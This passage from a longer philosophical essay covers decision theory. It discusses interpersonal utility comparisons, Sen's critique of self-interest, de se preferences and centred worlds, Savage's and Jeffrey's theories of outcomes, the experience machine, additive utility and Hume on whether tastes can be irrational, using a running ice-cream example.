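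List accepts that evidence about behaviour doesn't settle these comparisons, but denies that this makes them impossible. He likens them to translation. W. V. Quine imagined a foreign speaker who says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. Her behaviour fits both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" as translations, and we rely on linguistic convention to choose. We could likewise choose between rival utility scales by assuming that some observable response always goes with the same amount of utility. That would be reasonable, but we could not derive the assumption from anyone's preferences.

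### Two proposals for a common scale

The simplest proposal is to give everyone's best outcome a utility of 1 and everyone's worst a utility of 0. This is often defended as a way of treating people equally, but Hausman defends it differently in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). Suppose that a person's welfare consists entirely in how far the world satisfies her preferences. If Jill and Ira are both at the bottom of their rankings, the world doesn't satisfy either's preferences at all, so neither can be worse off than the other. Anyone who thinks Jill might still be worse off must mean something else by welfare, such as a feeling. Hausman concludes that on this view of welfare the 0-to-1 rule is the only correct one, provided that people's utilities have an upper and a lower limit.

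The main objection is that the rule makes comparisons depend on extremes that seem irrelevant. If the scale covers only ice cream, the utilities in the table already follow the rule, and jalapeño bubble-gum has the higher sum. Now suppose Rosa hears about durian ice cream for the first time. She thinks it would be as far below vanilla as vanilla is below jalapeño bubble-gum, while Sam ranks it somewhere in the middle. Durian becomes Rosa's new 0, so vanilla rises to 0.5 on her scale and the sums become 1.4 for jalapeño bubble-gum and 1.5 for vanilla. The result has changed to vanilla because Rosa learned about a flavour that nobody was going to buy.

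Hausman's version of the rule uses a person's ranking of everything she has conceived of, so it doesn't depend on which options happen to be available. But he admits that, under this rule, people who are good at imagining bliss will count as worse off than others, and people who are good at imagining misery as better off. He takes this as a reason to deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. She adds that if we reject every account of welfare that doesn't yield ethically acceptable comparisons, we may have to reject other plausible accounts too.

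Harsanyi himself proposes to explain why people's utilities differ. Let A stand for a person's circumstances and R for her psychological characteristics, which reflect her genes, education and experience. The laws of psychology determine how much utility someone with characteristics R gets in circumstances A, so a single function V(A, R) gives everyone's utility. To compare Rosa with Sam, we estimate V for Rosa's circumstances and characteristics and then for Sam's. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, describes this as putting oneself in other people's shoes. Harsanyi concedes that we know little about V and will often make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but these mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless.

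Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that a function of this kind can't do what Harsanyi wants. In his example, someone's preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) depend on her age (t). We can represent them with either of these formulas:

- (t/100) · log c + (1 − t/100) · log e
- log c + (100/t − 1) · log e

At any given age, the second formula is the first multiplied by 100/t, so both rank every mixture of comfort and excitement the same way. Suppose a life has 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and use logarithms to base 10. Between the ages of 20 and 50, the first formula rises from 1.2 to 1.5, while the second falls from 6 to 3. We can't tell from either change whether she is better off at 50. Her age affects her preferences, but neither formula represents any preference about age.

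The same problem affects V. Even with a complete psychology of preference, we would know only how people with Rosa's character and people with Sam's character each rank things. We could still rescale the numbers for each character separately, just as we multiplied Sam's utilities by 10. Harsanyi could avoid this by treating utility as an amount of satisfaction that the laws of psychology govern directly, but then utility would no longer be merely a representation of preferences.

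He might instead appeal to what people would prefer if they could choose both a life and the character that goes with it. Greaves and Lederman call these extended preferences. For instance, Makena might prefer being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence, with his preferences, and eating fish. A ranking of such alternatives compares two people's situations, but people may rank them differently. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's character than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, because he values contributing to knowledge, and he expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Greaves and Lederman also doubt that everyone shares the same extended preferences. They argue that a theory of welfare built on them must either contradict people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons unsettled, or have other unattractive commitments.

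### Utility and self-interest

Rosa's utility function represents her preferences. If she ranks outcomes by how many children get an ice cream, the function gives higher numbers to outcomes in which more children get one, and she can maximise her expected utility by giving away her own cone. The function is hers because it represents her ranking, which need not depend on her own welfare. Even philosophers who identify welfare with the satisfaction of preferences usually count only self-regarding preferences. Otherwise, as Greaves and Lederman note, whatever moves someone to donate to charity would count as part of her own good.

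Economists have often blurred the distinction. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen explains how definitions can make this look unavoidable. Revealed preference theory defines your preferences by your choices. If economists then call the resulting numbers your personal utility, you will appear to maximise your own utility as long as your choices are consistent, whether you are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Sen calls this "definitional egoism". We can learn nothing from it about people's motives, because no consistent behaviour could count against it.

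Sen's other worry is about a motive he calls commitment. Suppose Rosa gives the last scoop of jalapeño bubble-gum to a child behind her in the queue. If the child's disappointment would have spoiled her afternoon, she acts from what Sen calls sympathy, since her own welfare depends on the child's. If she would have forgotten the child within a minute and gives up the scoop only because she thinks she should, she acts from commitment, which can lead her to choose what she expects will leave her worse off. Saying in both cases that she preferred to give the scoop away hides this difference. Sen objects that economists expect one ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. He writes that a person "must be a bit of a fool" if she has no use for these distinctions.

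A decision theorist can reply that a utility function needn't serve all of these purposes. It represents Rosa's preferences in Hausman's total sense, which already take in what she thinks she owes to other people. We can describe her welfare with a separate ranking and distinguish sympathy from commitment when we explain her preferences. I think this reply succeeds, but anyone who gives it concedes much of what Sen wanted. If preferences can rest on commitment, economists can't infer that people are better off just because they got what they preferred.

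Sen also thought we need more structure to describe moral judgement. Harsanyi had already given each person separate rankings for her ethical and personal preferences. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen objected that this gives her no basis for choosing when the two conflict, and suggested that people also rank their rankings. Rosa might wish she were more willing to give away scoops. Her ranking of flavours and scoops records how she resolves each conflict, but not that wish.

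Sen's later paper *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality* argues that it can be rational to follow rules that go beyond pursuing one's own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. This claim is harder for the standard theory to accommodate. Rosa might let a hurried stranger go ahead of her without making his punctuality one of her goals. A defender of the standard theory can write the rule into the outcome and say that she prefers the outcome in which she has been courteous. A utility function can then represent her choice, but Sen would say that it misdescribes her reasons.

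### Preferences about oneself

Two spectators at the chess game might disagree as sharply as Anna and Boris, with one hoping that White wins and the other that Black does, but neither hope is about the spectator who has it. Anna and Boris, however, each want to be the one who wins. They want opposite results, but in another sense they want the same thing, which each would express as "I win". Normally we can ignore this, because Anna knows that she is playing White and can replace "I win" with "White wins", which is true or false of the world as a whole. She could not make this replacement if she didn't know who she was.

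David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) describes two gods who know every fact about what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about what the world is like. A complete description of the world can therefore leave out which of its inhabitants one is.

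Some philosophers would say that the gods are missing a fact. There might be another world, exactly like theirs in every quality, in which the two gods have swapped places, and perhaps they don't know which of these worlds is theirs. Lewis replies that we can suppose they know this too. A god who is certain that the swapped world isn't his still might not know which of the two mountains in his own world he lives on.

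Preferences have the same gap. Lewis supposes that both gods like their world better than any other and don't care which god they are. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new preference but would still prefer the same world, so a utility function that assigns one number to each world could not represent the new preference.

Quine considered a similar problem. A cat running from a dog wants to be on a roof. But a possible world might contain one cat like him on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, so it is unclear whether he wants that world or fears it. Quine suggested using *centred worlds*, which pair a world with a point in space and time, in this case the centre of gravity of the cat's pineal gland. It is simpler to mark an inhabitant instead of a point, as Lewis also suggests. The world with two cats then gives us two centred worlds, one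 for each cat, and the fleeing cat wants to be the one on the roof and fears being the one in the dog's jaws.

We also need to mark a time. Lewis looks forward to the evening when he has finished graduate admissions and can think "Thank goodness that's over!" What will please him then is that the work is in the past. This can't be a fact about the calendar, because he already knows the date on which the work will end. A centred world here is therefore a world together with a person and a time.

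According to Lewis, very little else in decision theory has to change. We assign probabilities and utilities to centred worlds and calculate expected utility as before. He illustrates this with Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac whom he borrows from John Perry. Lingens knows that one amnesiac is lost in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, and another in Harvard's Widener library, where the way out is up. He also knows that he is one of the two. There are four possible worlds, depending on what the two amnesiacs do, but eight cases for him to consider:

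| World | If he is at Stanford | If he is at Widener |
|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Good | Bad |
| Both go up | Bad | Good |
| Stanford down, Widener up | Good | Good |
| Stanford up, Widener down | Bad | Bad |

We can't assign a single utility to the world in which both go down, because he escapes if he is at Stanford and stays lost if he is at Widener. With centred worlds, we can assign a utility of 1 to each case in which he escapes and 0 to each case in which he stays lost. If he thinks it 70% likely that he is at Stanford, going down has an expected utility of 0.7 and going up has 0.3, so he should go down.

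Some philosophers doubt that these cases raise a special problem and compare them to Frege's puzzle, in which someone can know that the morning star is bright without knowing that the evening star is, although both are Venus. Torre and Weber reply in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that objective information can resolve Frege's cases, since we need only tell the person that the two are the same planet. It can't by itself resolve cases like the two gods, who already have all the objective information.

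Centred worlds also let us state what Anna and Boris have in common. Both might have a function that gives 1 to any centred world whose central person wins and 0 to any whose central person loses. White's victory is one world, but the centred world with Anna at its centre gets a different number from the one with Boris at its centre. The two spectators share no such function, because each cares which colour wins, not who they themselves are.

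Lewis's account also removes one obstacle to extended preferences. Adler objected that there is no possible world in which Makena *is* Laurence, so it is hard to see what she would be preferring if she preferred to be him. Lewis says that he might want to be a poached egg, although no possible egg is him. He would want to have a property that plenty of eggs actually have. Makena can likewise compare Laurence's place in the world with her own without supposing that she could have been Laurence. But she and Laurence may rank those places differently, so Broome's question about whose ranking to use remains.

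## What makes an outcome complete

So far we have named Rosa's outcomes by flavour, assuming that her possible afternoons differ in nothing else she cares about. Without that assumption, a flavour isn't an outcome. Rosa might eat jalapeño bubble-gum when she is hungry and among friends, or when she feels ill and has already had three cones, and she doesn't rank these afternoons equally.

In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman says that he has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" when those words are the whole description, because his choice depends on the time of day, the weather and what he is eating. He therefore follows Kenneth Arrow in holding that a description of an option must include "everything that matters to the agent". If the description leaves out something that matters, the agent's preferences will seem to change whenever that thing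 changes. When Hausman says that he prefers beer, he is abbreviating a comparison between two complete states of the world, one in which he drinks a beer and one in which he doesn't.

Under Arrow's condition, whether an outcome is complete depends on what the agent cares about. If Rosa doesn't care which hand the server uses, we can treat two afternoons that differ only in this respect as one outcome, but they are different outcomes for a superstitious customer who does care. A full world state is detailed enough for almost anyone, although each of Lewis's two gods would also need to know which god he was.

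Johanna Thoma objects that this separates decision theory from everyday explanation. We might explain someone's choice by saying that they like beer, whereas decision theorists work with preferences that never vary with context, because the outcomes already include the context. Hausman replies that she attaches too much importance to an idealisation. His reply is convincing only if we can say how everyday preferences relate to idealised ones.

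### Other things equal

Suppose that two things matter to Rosa besides the flavour: what she had for lunch, and whether Sam is with her. With two flavours, this gives eight outcomes. Here are her utilities for them, on a cardinal scale:

| Situation | Jalapeño bubble-gum | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lunch, alone | 6 | 3 |
| Plain lunch, with Sam | 10 | 7 |
| Hot curry, alone | 1 | 4 |
| Hot curry, with Sam | 5 | 8 |

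These numbers represent her preferences all things considered. A preference *other things equal* compares outcomes that differ in only one feature. Rosa prefers Sam's company, other things equal, because his presence adds 4 whatever she has eaten. She has no such preference for jalapeño bubble-gum over vanilla, because she prefers vanilla after a curry. But after a plain lunch she does prefer jalapeño bubble-gum, other things equal.

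Even that doesn't determine how Rosa ranks outcomes that differ in several ways. After a plain lunch, she ranks vanilla with Sam (7) above jalapeño bubble-gum alone (6), so she can cross the street to share Sam's vanilla without having changed her mind about flavours.

When Rosa says "I prefer jalapeño", she may mean that she would choose it without knowing which situation she was in. She probably doesn't mean that she prefers it in every situation. To make sense of a preference like hers, we need a theory of preferences between incomplete descriptions, and decision theorists have two main ones.

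### Savage's small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility to agents who have to rely on their own judgements of probability. He defines a *state* as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A *consequence*, his term for an outcome, is anything that may happen to the agent. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

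In Savage's example, a man comes home to find that his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl, and it may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
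| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

If the man doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage divides each state into one where it would and one where it wouldn't. If a spoiled omelette would force him to make another decision, Savage builds that decision into the act, as in "break it into the bowl and, in case of disaster, have toast".

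If we kept going, a whole life would become a single decision, with the agent choosing one policy now for every contingency she could face. Savage calls this the "Look before you leap" principle and finds it "utterly ridiculous" when taken to extremes, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. So we work with a *small world*, which ignores most distinctions. "The brown egg is rotten" is a complete state if we consider only the one brown egg in a dozen. If we consider the whole dozen, it doesn't specify whether each of the other eleven is rotten, so it covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states.

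In a *small world*, Savage's term for a simplified description of a decision, the things we treat as outcomes have uncertain consequences of their own. In his example, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. The small world counts the two cars and the money as outcomes. But the convertible is worth more if Jones manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm, and the money is worth more if someone in his family falls ill. In the *grand world*, which includes all these possibilities, owning the convertible is an act with uncertain consequences. Savage concludes that a true consequence is an idealisation that perhaps nobody can approximate well.

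Treating uncertain prospects as outcomes can mislead us even when the agent's preferences meet all of Savage's conditions. Suppose Rosa thinks hot and cold weather are equally likely tomorrow. For her, a free ice cream cone has a utility of 3 if it is hot and 1 if it is cold, and no cone has a utility of 0. A ticket that gives her a cone only if it is hot has an expected utility of 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, and a ticket that gives her a cone only if it is cold has an expected utility of 1/2 × 1 = 0.5.

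Now suppose we treat "a cone" as a single outcome with a utility of 2, its average. To explain why she prefers the hot-weather ticket, we have to attribute to her a belief she doesn't hold, that the weather will probably be hot. Her preferences fit perfectly if we give hot weather a probability of 3/4, because 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 and 1/4 × 2 = 0.5.

Savage gives the general formula. Let g and h be two small-world outcomes, with h the better on average. If P(B) is the agent's real probability for an event B, her small-world preferences will suggest the probability

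Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

The numerator is the average advantage of h over g when B holds, and the denominator is its average advantage overall. For Rosa's cone, this gives 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4. Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* if the two probabilities always agree, and a *pseudo-microcosm* if it meets his conditions but the probabilities may differ. He thought there was little danger of mistaking one for the other, but he couldn't find a practical test and took this as a reason for caution. Drawing numbered tickets from a drum is safe, because for most people the numbers don't affect how much a prize is worth.

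The mistake can affect decisions too. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* points out that Savage's conditions don't guarantee that maximising expected utility within a small world is best unless lotteries in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. An ice cream stall owner who considers a bet on sunshine by itself might overrate it, because it pays out on days when he is already earning well and needs the money less.

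Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, thinks Savage had another reason for confining his theory to small worlds. The theory requires only that an agent's decisions be consistent. To make them consistent, she has to consider what she would think after learning each thing she might learn, and revise any judgements that clash. She can do this only if she can list the possibilities in advance. Binmore thinks that scientists and investors often can't, and that they may reasonably change their minds when something happens whose implications they hadn't explored. On this view, a description of an outcome can be incomplete because nobody knows what else it should include.

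### Acts that could not happen

Savage's theory also has a difficulty within small worlds. He defines a preference between two outcomes as a preference between two *constant acts*, each of which yields its outcome in every state. He also assumes that learning which event has occurred never reverses a preference between outcomes, which forces him to describe outcomes in detail.

Savage illustrates this with someone who is going on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. If the outcomes are owning one or the other, she might prefer the bathing suit until she learns the picnic will be nowhere near water. He replies that the real outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while everyone else swims.

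But once we describe outcomes this fully, most constant acts become impossible. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that a constant act yielding the six-egg omelette would have to produce it even when the sixth egg is rotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of drinking lemonade in hot weather, which a constant act would have to bring about even when the weather is cold.

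Savage's theory requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Broome calls this requirement the Rectangular Field Assumption. In the omelette example, six outcomes and two states make 36 acts. Three of the outcomes involve a good sixth egg and three involve a rotten one, so only 3 × 3 = 9 of these acts make sense. None of the six constant acts, which give the same outcome in both states, is among them.

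*Savage, Leonard James* notes that we also can't count risk as part of an outcome. An act is risky only if its outcome varies from state to state, so a constant act, which has the same outcome in every state, could never yield "getting nothing after taking a risk". Many people would mind that outcome more than simply getting nothing.

James Dreier argues that the problem is not very important, but the Stanford Encyclopedia says it is hard to see how or why a rational agent would form preferences over nonsensical acts. Another response is to replace each outcome with a sum of money that the agent values equally, since she could receive money in any state. Gaifman and Liu reject this because it isn't clear what sum is equivalent to a six-egg omelette for a man whose task is to finish making one, and because much of the theory's appeal was that it applied to more than money.

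Their own solution uses only two constant acts, a better one, b, and a worse one, w, so the man with the eggs doesn't have to imagine making a good omelette with a rotten egg. They prove that two are enough for any problem with finitely many acts, events and outcomes. Savage's method of deriving the agent's probabilities needs no other constant acts. We can then measure the utility of any act ranked between b and w as we measured Rosa's utility for pistachio, except that the probabilities now come from the agent's own beliefs.

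This removes most of the impossible acts, but b and w must each be worth the same in every state, and we can't learn from the agent's preferences whether they are. Rosa's choices between tickets are as consistent with the assumption that a cone is always worth 2 as they are with the truth. *State-Dependent Utilities* argues that Savage's small-world problem is an instance of this, in which two equivalent representations treat different acts as constant. If the exchange rate between two currencies depends on the state, fixed sums in the two currencies can't both have a constant value. The paper shows how to find a unique utility function without assuming that any prize has a constant value, but only by introducing a new kind of hypothetical act.

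James Joyce replaces constant acts with the condition that the agent could extend her preferences coherently to a richer set of options. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* considers three other ways of dealing with incoherent acts and finds that each limits what experimenters can learn about people's beliefs from their choices. Incoherent acts cause the most trouble for this kind of inference. Someone who already knows her own probabilities can assign utilities to the six outcomes in the omelette table and calculate which act is best, without considering any impossible acts.

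### Jeffrey's propositions

Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory treats states, acts and outcomes all as propositions, so it doesn't need constant acts. An agent's beliefs and preferences both concern propositions, which philosophers often identify with sets of possible worlds. For example, the proposition that Rosa eats jalapeño bubble-gum is the set of all worlds in which she does. Her acts differ from other propositions only in that she can make them true.

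The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Jeffrey's formula. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the different ways in which p could be true, the desirability of p is their average desirability, weighted by how likely each is if p is true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p).

Suppose Rosa is planning tomorrow's ice cream. She gives a plain lunch a probability of 0.6 and a curry 0.4, and she thinks Sam is as likely to come as not, whatever she eats. Using the utilities in the earlier table:

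- Des(jalapeño) = 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.0
- Des(vanilla) = 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.4

This gives "I prefer jalapeño" an exact meaning. The statement is true of Rosa today, although she would prefer vanilla after a curry. It would become false if she thought she was more likely to have a curry than a plain lunch.

The probabilities in the formula depend on p, which matters when an act affects what else happens. Sam likes vanilla best, so suppose he is more likely to come if Rosa orders it, with a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The desirability of vanilla then rises to 6.4, and she should order it.

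Savage's theory might have led us to the wrong answer. One of his main conditions is the *sure-thing principle*. His example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the election, and also if he knew that the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it even without knowing who will win. Rosa would prefer jalapeño bubble-gum if she knew that Sam was coming, and also if she knew that he wasn't. But it doesn't follow that she should order it, because her order affects whether he comes.

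To apply the principle correctly, we have to choose states that her order doesn't affect, such as "Sam would come only for vanilla". The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. His lifespan seems a natural choice of state, but it depends on his decision, so Savage would have to use his body's susceptibility to smoke instead. Jeffrey's theory lets an agent describe the problem as she sees it, even if the states depend on her choice.

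Jeffrey's theory doesn't require complete outcomes either. Rosa can assign a desirability to "I eat jalapeño" without describing the rest of the afternoon, because she has beliefs about how it might go. The mathematician Ethan Bolker's representation theorem for the theory even rules out complete outcomes, because it assumes that we can always divide a proposition into more detailed ones, for instance by adding how a coin would land. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, explain that the propositions then behave like regions of a line, with single points ignored. We can keep adding detail to a proposition, but we never reach a fully specified world.

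The main drawback is that we can infer less about beliefs from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ on which of two propositions is more likely. For example, if all desirabilities lie between −1 and 1 and average 0 over all worlds, we can replace P(X) with P(X) × (1 + Des(X)/2) and Des(X) with Des(X) / (1 + Des(X)/2) for every proposition X without changing the preferences.

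The new desirabilities rank all propositions as before, because the new value rises whenever the old one does. Multiplying a proposition's probability by its desirability also gives the same result as before, so Jeffrey's formula still holds. But suppose X had a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 0.9, while its negation had a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −0.6. Their probabilities are now 0.58 and 0.42, so X is now more likely than its negation. As with Rosa's cone, we have moved some of the value into the probabilities.

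This can't happen if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Otherwise, we need more information about the agent. Joyce adds the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, and Richard Bradley adds preferences about conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, we will stay in".

Mongin and Baccelli object that Joyce abandons the traditional aim of deriving beliefs from preferences alone, and that the theory excludes propositions with zero probability, which matter in game theory. They also think that Savage's difficulties call for a clearer distinction between states, acts and outcomes, and that Jeffrey only blurs it. This last objection seems too strong for the problem of constant acts, which arose because Savage requires agents to have preferences over acts that could not happen, a requirement Jeffrey drops.

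### Facts nobody experiences

Neither theory limits which features of the world an agent may care about. Outcomes can include history, since Rosa may prefer a cone she paid for to an identical one she stole. They can also include how an agent acts, since Anna may value checkmate only if she didn't distract Boris while he was thinking. Some philosophers even include the options the agent turned down, although this makes it harder to say when preferences are inconsistent.

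It is less obvious whether outcomes can include facts the agent never experiences. Savage seems undecided. His examples of consequences include the well-being of others and the will of God, which might never affect what a person feels. Yet he also calls consequences "states of the person" and, in discussing Jones, "sure experiences of the deciding person".

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), helps to decide between these views. Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You could choose a lifetime of experiences in advance, and once inside you would think they were real. Nozick expects us to refuse to plug in. He concludes that we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not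 just to have experiences that make it seem so.

Whether or not people ought to refuse the machine, some preferences can depend on more than experiences. Suppose Rosa prefers a life in which she is friends with Sam to a life on the machine that feels exactly the same. These are then different outcomes for her. A utility function that depended only on her experiences would give them the same number, so it couldn't represent her preference. Someone who cares only about experiences can have such a function, and he will be happy to plug in.

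But refusing to plug in is weak evidence of such a preference. Rosa might distrust the machine, worry about the people she would leave behind, or be attached to her present life. We could test the last explanation by telling her she has been on the machine all along and asking whether she wants to leave.

A reader's comment on Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* gives a simpler case. Your best friend is dying, and you can use only one of two pills. Pill A would cure him but leave you convinced for the rest of your life that he had died. Pill B would let him die but leave you convinced that he had recovered and moved to another planet, and you would hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Pill B would give you better experiences, but most of us would surely give him Pill A.

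De Blanc is replying to an argument that such a choice can't be what it seems, because your decisions depend only on your state of mind, so you can only compare the experiences you expect to have. On this view, someone who dies to save others must expect enormous satisfaction in their last few moments. De Blanc answers that this confuses the mind making the decision with the future minds it imagines. Your thinking about the pills happens in your own head, but it can be about your friend's health as well as your future feelings.

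Another commenter objects that we have access only to our own perceptions, so a utility function can take only perceptions as input. This objection confuses utility with probability. Your perceptions affect how likely you think it is that Pill A will work, but you can care about whether it works even if you will never find out.

### The number of outcomes

If agents can care about so much, there will be very many complete outcomes. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number, so n features give 2ⁿ outcomes. In Savage's example, a dozen eggs that may each be good or rotten have 4,096 possible descriptions. Someone who assigned one utility per second without stopping would need 12 days to cover the 1,048,576 outcomes that twenty features give, and 34 years for thirty features.

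The usual shortcut is to assume that utility is *additive*, so that we can assign a number to each feature separately and add them up:

u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

For twenty yes-or-no features, we now need only twenty numbers, one for the difference each feature makes. This works only if the function is additive, meaning that the difference a feature makes never depends on the other features. In Rosa's table, Sam's company always adds 4, so we can treat it separately. But we have to consider flavour and lunch together, because choosing jalapeño bubble-gum instead of vanilla adds 3 after a plain lunch and subtracts 3 after a curry.

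Additivity can fail even when no preference reverses. Suppose the woman going on a picnic has a utility of 0 for having neither a bathing suit nor a lake, 1 for a suit without a lake, 2 for a lake without a suit, and 10 for both. She prefers having the suit whether or not there is a lake, and prefers being at the lake whether or not she has a suit. If we cared only about the order of the four outcomes, we could replace the 10 with a 3 and get an additive function.

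The problem appears when she compares two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss. The first gives her either both the suit and the lake or neither, and the second gives her either just the suit or just the lake. Each gives her a 1/2 chance of the suit and a 1/2 chance of the lake, so every additive function assigns them the same expected utility. But her own utilities average 5 for the first and 1.5 for the second. For an additive function to represent an agent's preferences over lotteries, the agent must therefore care only about the probability of each feature separately, and not about which features come together.

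Additive functions are more widely useful when there are no lotteries. In 1960 Debreu gave conditions under which an additive function represents a ranking of outcomes with three or more features. The main condition is that the agent's preferences about any group of features don't depend on the other features. People who add up the value of successive days similarly assume that today's ice cream cone is worth the same whatever they ate yesterday.

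When only some features interact, we can group those that do. Rosa's utility is the sum of one number for her combination of flavour and lunch (6, 3, 1 or 4) and another for her company (0 or 4), so six numbers replace eight. Twenty yes-or-no features that interact only within ten separate pairs need 40 numbers instead of more than a million. But we have to know which features interact. If we had watched Rosa only after plain lunches and assumed that her utility was additive across all three features, we would expect her to order jalapeño bubble-gum after a curry. When she ordered vanilla, we would wrongly conclude that her tastes had changed.

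## The argument that odd tastes are not irrational

Russell and Norvig say that we can't call someone irrational for preferring jalapeño bubble-gum ice cream to chocolate chip. The usual argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another and rest on no false belief.
2. A single preference between two complete outcomes can't fail either requirement.
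3. So no single preference between complete outcomes is irrational.

The second premise depends on the outcomes being complete. If Rosa prefers the green tub of ice cream to the brown one because she thinks the green one is pistachio, when it is mint, her preference rests on a false belief. But a complete outcome includes everything she cares about, including how the ice cream tastes, so if she compares two complete outcomes, she has nothing important left to be wrong about. She might still fail to imagine one of them properly, and a defender of the argument will have to treat that as a kind of false belief.

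A single preference between two different outcomes can't be inconsistent by itself either, because some complete and transitive ranking will always contain it. A single preference between lotteries can be, if we accept von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption that only the overall probabilities matter. For example, it is inconsistent to prefer a coin toss that yields vanilla either way to vanilla for certain. For outcomes, the second premise looks fairly safe, and most of the dispute is about the first.

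### Hume on reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume attacks the idea that reason and passion compete to control what we do. He uses "passion" to mean desires as well as emotions.

Hume argues that reason alone can't produce an action. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and if he didn't care about the debt, the total would not move him to do anything. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to us if we are indifferent to both. He also thinks that only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, so reason can't oppose a passion either, and he calls it "the slave of the passions".

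Hume's other argument bears more directly on tastes. A belief represents things as being a certain way and is false if they aren't, but Hume thinks a passion represents nothing. He says his anger no more refers to other objects than his being over five feet tall does. A passion therefore can't contradict the truth, so it can't be contrary to reason.

This seems wrong as a description of desire, because Rosa's desire for ice cream is plainly about ice cream. A better way to make the point uses a distinction from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*: with our beliefs we try to answer the question of what the world is like, and with our desires, the question of what we want it to be like. If Rosa believed she was about to get jalapeño bubble-gum and gets vanilla, she was mistaken, but if she only wanted jalapeño bubble-gum, she is disappointed and hasn't made a mistake.

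Hume writes that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". Nor would it be contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he acknowledges to be his lesser good to his greater. Because he acknowledges that it is the lesser, he can't have misjudged which good is greater.

Hume allows that we can call a passion unreasonable in two cases. The first is when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there. The second is when it leads us to choose means that won't achieve our end, because we have misjudged causes and effects. He might long for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, but his longing will stop once you convince him that it isn't. Even in these cases, he adds, the judgement is unreasonable, strictly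 speaking, and not the passion.

Philosophers now usually distinguish false beliefs from irrational ones. If Rosa orders the jalapeño bubble-gum because a friend she trusts told her it tastes of strawberries, she is mistaken but hardly irrational.

The exceptions apply only to desires that depend on beliefs. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, you want to be invited to a party, stop wanting it when you hear that Bob will be there, and want it again when you hear about the free beer. Your basic desires may not have changed. The book argues that any set of beliefs is compatible with any assignment of utilities to outcomes that settle everything the agent cares about. If someone's ultimate goal is to help a distant stranger, no discovery about the world will make that goal incoherent. This is the best case for the first premise, because it is hard to see what evidence could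 show a basic desire to be wrong.

Most of us still feel that a man who would let the world perish to save his finger is unreasonable. Hume's explanation is that some passions, such as the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that we hardly feel them, and we mistake them for reason. On this account, when we call the man unreasonable, we have noticed that he lacks a passion nearly everyone else has. The explanation is ingenious, but a critic can explain the same reaction more simply by saying that the preference is unreasonable and we recognize it as such.

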